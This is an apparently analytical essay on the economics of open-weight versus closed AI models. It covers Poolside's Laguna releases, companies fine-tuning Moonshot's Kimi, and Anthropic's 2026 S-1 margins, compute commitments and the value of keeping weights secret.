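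Other companies have gone further and turned an open model into their own product. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. Cognition also trained its coding model SWE-2.1 on a Moonshot base.

A company that does this starts with weights that have already been through most of the expensive training. It gives the model many coding tasks inside its own harness and rewards the attempts that pass the tests, so the model learns that product's tools and conventions. The company then runs the model on rented GPUs and no longer pays a supplier such as Anthropic for those requests.

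Sernau expected something like this, although hobbyists with laptops have turned out to matter less than companies with large budgets. Cursor and Cognition know a lot about coding models, so their choice to build on free ones is fairly strong evidence for the commodity argument. But they also paid to improve those models, which shows that the free versions weren't enough for them, and they can keep the improvements secret.

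An application company may also want its own model because its supplier may become its competitor. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic introduced Claude for Legal. Cursor and Cognition compete with Anthropic's Claude Code, so they might build on Kimi even if Claude were better and cost the same.

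Customers who reject Chinese hosting can still buy access to a Chinese model hosted elsewhere. Fireworks, for example, offers Kimi K3 on servers in the United States with zero data retention. This removes one of the closed vendors' selling points, although companies worried about what a developer trained into the weights may still refuse to use the model.

### What Poolside sells

Poolside started with a more secretive business, selling its models to customers who ran them on isolated networks. It therefore had to ship weights to places it couldn't monitor. It didn't release a model to the public until April 2026, when it announced two in *Introducing Laguna XS.2 and Laguna M.1* (Kant and Warner, 2026). Poolside published the weights of the small Laguna XS.2 but initially shared those of the much larger M.1 only on request, with small teams at start-ups, universities and other institutions.

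Kant and Warner, who run Poolside, wrote that putting the model in other people's hands was the fastest way to improve it. They also wanted to build up open-weight development in the West. Poolside made open weights its default in June and later released Laguna S 2.1 as an open-weight model.

Releasing its weights probably cost Poolside much less than it would have cost Anthropic. For a vendor considering on-premises deployment, open weights remove the loss from leaks and the cost of protecting against them. They also displace hosted sales, but Poolside probably had few to lose because it had only just begun selling to the public. Its existing customers already had the weights on their premises and were paying for a system that worked there.

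Poolside can still charge for installing and supporting models inside a customer's network. It also bought Fern Labs, whose staff had built long-running agents for work where mistakes have serious consequences, and it now combines such agents with its models and on-site systems. A bank could download Laguna for free and still pay Poolside to make it work on the bank's own code. It would mostly be paying for engineering work, which nobody can copy by downloading the model's weights.

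Hosting is a less certain source of income. According to Air Street Press, Poolside's own service handled 450 billion tokens in Laguna S 2.1's first week, more than the company had planned GPUs for. At a guessed average price of $1 per million tokens, that would bring in $450,000 a week, or about $23 million a year. Poolside trained the model on 4,096 NVIDIA H200 GPUs and published it 60 days after training began. If it used all the GPUs for the whole period at $4 an hour, they cost about $24 million. A year of hosting at the first week's rate would barely cover this, even before the cost of serving requests, and other hosts can offer the same model for less.

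Poolside also released a desktop program for running several coding agents at once. It works with a customer's existing Claude Code, Codex or Gemini subscription and doesn't send those requests through Poolside. A developer can hand a session from one agent to another, so one can plan the work and another can write the code. Developers who prefer another company's model can therefore still use a Poolside product, but the program also makes it very easy for them to leave Laguna.

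Rivals can also earn money from Poolside's work. IBM supports Laguna in Bob, and a consulting firm could install Laguna at the bank without Poolside's help, so Poolside has to persuade customers that it knows the model best. Poolside is private and doesn't publish accounts, so outsiders can't tell how well this works.

### Who gains when models are cheap

Suppose a company is willing to spend $10,000 a month on a coding agent, with $4,000 going to the model and $6,000 to GPUs. If the model becomes free, the company can spend the other $4,000 on more GPUs. A second company that was willing to spend only $7,000 can now afford an agent too. The GPU seller can therefore sell more to the first company and start selling to the second without changing its price.

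NVIDIA therefore has a commercial reason to promote open models. In July 2026 it signed an open letter supporting them, together with Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. The letter argued that open models improve security and help countries and companies control their own technology, and that the world needs both open and closed frontier models. NVIDIA also publishes its own Nemotron models.

Cloud companies gain in a similar way because they rent out GPUs. Amazon gives away Ergo and sells the computing to run it. It also sells Claude through Bedrock and owns a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Amazon can earn money whether its customers choose open or closed models, so its release of Ergo is weak evidence of which it expects them to choose.

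A cheap model helps a toolmaker by lowering the cost of its product. JetBrains gives away Mellum's weights and sells editors and a managed service. But tools can become commodities too. Cline and Aider are free, and a toolmaker will have trouble charging for an ordinary product when every rival can use the same open model.

Companies that promote open models have good reasons to do so even if those models are worse than closed ones. They can pay for training out of other income, so their support makes cheap models more likely to exist. A vendor that sells only a model has no such income but still has to compete with those cheap models.

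### Anthropic's accounts

If the commodity argument were already true of frontier models, Anthropic should be struggling to charge more than its running costs. Anthropic disclosed its finances in its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, and added third-quarter figures in an amendment on 2 November. The table combines figures from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), and Sacra.

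| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | 132% | 144% | 47% |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating margin | −35% | 8% | −3% |
| Adjusted operating margin | About −12% | 19% | 15% |

Most of the first-quarter figures come from subtracting later quarters from totals for longer periods. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts adjusted profit for the first half of the year at $1.62 billion.

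The operating margin is the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business. The adjusted version excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions, including about $2 billion in the third quarter to match employees' donations. Excluding the donations is reasonable because they don't affect what customers pay for Claude. But stock-based pay is a real cost of keeping researchers, so the adjusted margin makes the business look somewhat better than it is. Neither margin includes the large accounting losses from the rising value of Anthropic's convertible notes, which are unrelated to the price of tokens.

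The ratio of revenue to computing costs is a better test of the commodity argument. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, some of it on work other than answering customers, such as developing new models. Customers therefore paid at least 1.72 times the cost of the computing behind their answers. In a pure commodity market the ratio would be close to 1, with a little added for staff and other costs.

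Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks* and Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* both gave a margin of 85%. That figure must exclude most of Anthropic's computing costs, which took 58% of revenue in the third quarter and about 48% in the second, so it can't be compared directly with the 15% in the table.

Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to the donations and to $5 billion of computing bought at short notice. Such capacity costs much more than capacity under long contracts. If Anthropic had paid a third less for it, the adjusted margin would have been about 25%. The fall from 19% to 15% was therefore due more to the price of GPUs than to competition from cheaper rivals.

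Prices came under some pressure. Anthropic estimated that price cuts with new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is 3.5% of third-quarter revenue, and customers' increased use added nine times as much.

Existing customers account for much of the growth. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much in total, even after accounting for those who left or spent less. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 in the past year. Customers would be unlikely to spend this much if anyone could replace the product with a free download.

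### What secrecy adds

Secrecy clearly matters to a vendor with a better model. If Anthropic had published the weights of Opus 5.5 on the day it released the model, hosts would have started selling Opus within days, and competition would have driven its price towards the cost of GPUs. Anthropic would have kept customers who wanted support or a single contract, but it probably would have lost much of its income from tokens.

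Keeping a model's weights secret does little to protect a vendor's profits once better models are available. Claude 4 Opus cost $75 per million output tokens in 2025, and Anthropic has never published its weights. Buyers have little reason to pay that price now, since Opus 5.5 is better and costs $20. Anthropic also keeps the weights of its current models secret, but it charges $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. These prices vary with what the models can do and what they cost to run.

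Anthropic's profit cannot be divided into a share from secrecy and a share from its lead. The lead determines how much more customers will pay for its model than for a rival's, and secrecy lets Anthropic collect the difference. Without either one, Anthropic would lose most of that extra income.

A later leak costs the vendor less, and the loss shrinks even faster when open models are catching up. Suppose a closed model initially earns an extra $100 million a month, and this amount falls steadily to zero over six months. A leak halfway through puts $75 million at risk, a quarter of the $300 million total.

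PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to twelve months. A 20-point lead would shrink to 10 points in that time. If each failure costs a customer $100, the extra amount the customer should pay would fall from $20 to $10 per task. The vendor would have to release a better model to keep charging the extra $20.

Anthropic kept its weights secret throughout the third quarter, yet its growth fell from 144% to 47%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this partly to Anthropic's models becoming less useful relative to its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. This is rough evidence, but if Mowshowitz is right, growth slowed partly because Anthropic lost some of its lead, and secrecy did not protect it.

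Other explanations are possible. Mowshowitz mentions the data-retention terms for Fable and a possible seasonal dip. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, suggests that demand for Claude Code may be close to saturation. Percentage growth also tends to fall as a company grows. The slowdown was milder in dollars, since Anthropic added $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third.

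### Computing, distribution, data and trust

A vendor can have advantages that would survive the publication of its weights.

**Computing capacity** can protect a vendor's profits. In a year when Anthropic had to pay high prices for extra GPUs and Poolside ran short after a single release, a company with capacity could sell tokens that its rivals couldn't produce. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and few companies could do the same. But capacity helps only while it is scarce, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have plenty of their own.

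**Distribution** through cloud companies gives Anthropic access to buyers who would be slow to approve a new supplier, because a company that already buys from Amazon can add Claude to its existing contract. Anthropic received 48% of its revenue through cloud partners, according to Latent Space. The cloud companies sell rival models on the same terms, though, so this helps Anthropic much more against a small start-up than against OpenAI. They could also readily sell an open model if customers came to prefer one.

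PitchBook estimates that Claude Code has 54% of the market for coding tools in large companies, and considers switching costs to be Anthropic's main protection against competitors. Companies have connected Claude Code to the systems that build, test and release their software, and have written their compliance rules around it. Leaving is inconvenient, but much of the work can carry over. Their tests and repositories stay where they are, and products such as Copilot and Poolside's desktop program let a developer choose another model in the same window. Switching costs are not high for the many companies that, according to Sacra, use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them after each release.

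Usage data probably helps toolmakers more than it helps Anthropic. Cursor can see whether a developer kept an agent's work, while Anthropic can't train on business customers' code without their permission. Anthropic still learns which products people buy and where they have trouble, which is useful but won't by itself teach a model to write better code.

Trust matters to a bank as much as a few points on a benchmark. The bank wants a supplier that will sign its contracts, pass its security review and still exist in three years. An established open-source vendor can offer this too, and a bank that runs the model itself has less need to trust anyone with its code. Anthropic's decision to retain Fable data showed that a closed vendor can make itself harder to trust even while its models are improving.

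Because of these advantages, a rival with an equal model wouldn't take all of Anthropic's customers at once, but they don't explain why those customers increased their spending ninefold in a year. The more likely cause is that agents became good enough to do much more of those customers' work, and Anthropic's agents were among the best.

### What happens if open models keep improving

Defenders of closed models can point out that customers demand more as models improve. By the time an open model can do a one-hour task, closed models may be able to do a two-hour task that nobody could delegate before. The open model then takes over the cheaper work, while the closed vendor moves on to work where failures cost more. Longer tasks usually take longer to check and repair, so a small difference in success rate can be worth a lot. Anthropic's revenue grew while its price for Opus fell by almost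 three-quarters, which fits this account well.

Someone also has to pay for open models. If competition drove prices down to the cost of running the models, developers that depend on selling them would have no money to develop the next one. Moonshot has a similar problem, which is presumably why it uses its licence to ask large hosts for an agreement. Companies such as NVIDIA and Amazon can fund open models from other sales, but they may not spend enough to match a laboratory that earns billions from its own models.

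Supporters of the commodity argument can reply that Anthropic's accounts describe an earlier market, because they end on 30 September, before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and before Ergo existed. Companies need months to test and approve a new model, so even Kimi K3, released in July, can't have affected the accounts much. A GPU shortage also keeps prices above cost for all vendors, including hosts of open models, and it may not last. And a customer that spends nine times as much in one year can still leave the next, without any dramatic break, by routing its easy tasks to a cheap model.

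Anthropic would have little time to adjust if its customers left. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that customers can leave at any time while Anthropic remains bound by its computing contracts. Anthropic expects to incur about $447.5 billion of its commitments before 2031, an average of roughly $105 billion a year. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue was $80 billion at the end of October. Revenue at that level wouldn't pay for the computing Anthropic has already agreed to buy, even if it kept every customer and never cut prices again.

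Investors expect Anthropic to do much better. Its share sale in November, at $83 a share, valued the company at more than $1.4 trillion, or about 140 times its annualized third-quarter adjusted operating profit. Open models will probably match Anthropic's current weights within a year, so investors must be betting that it will keep producing better ones.
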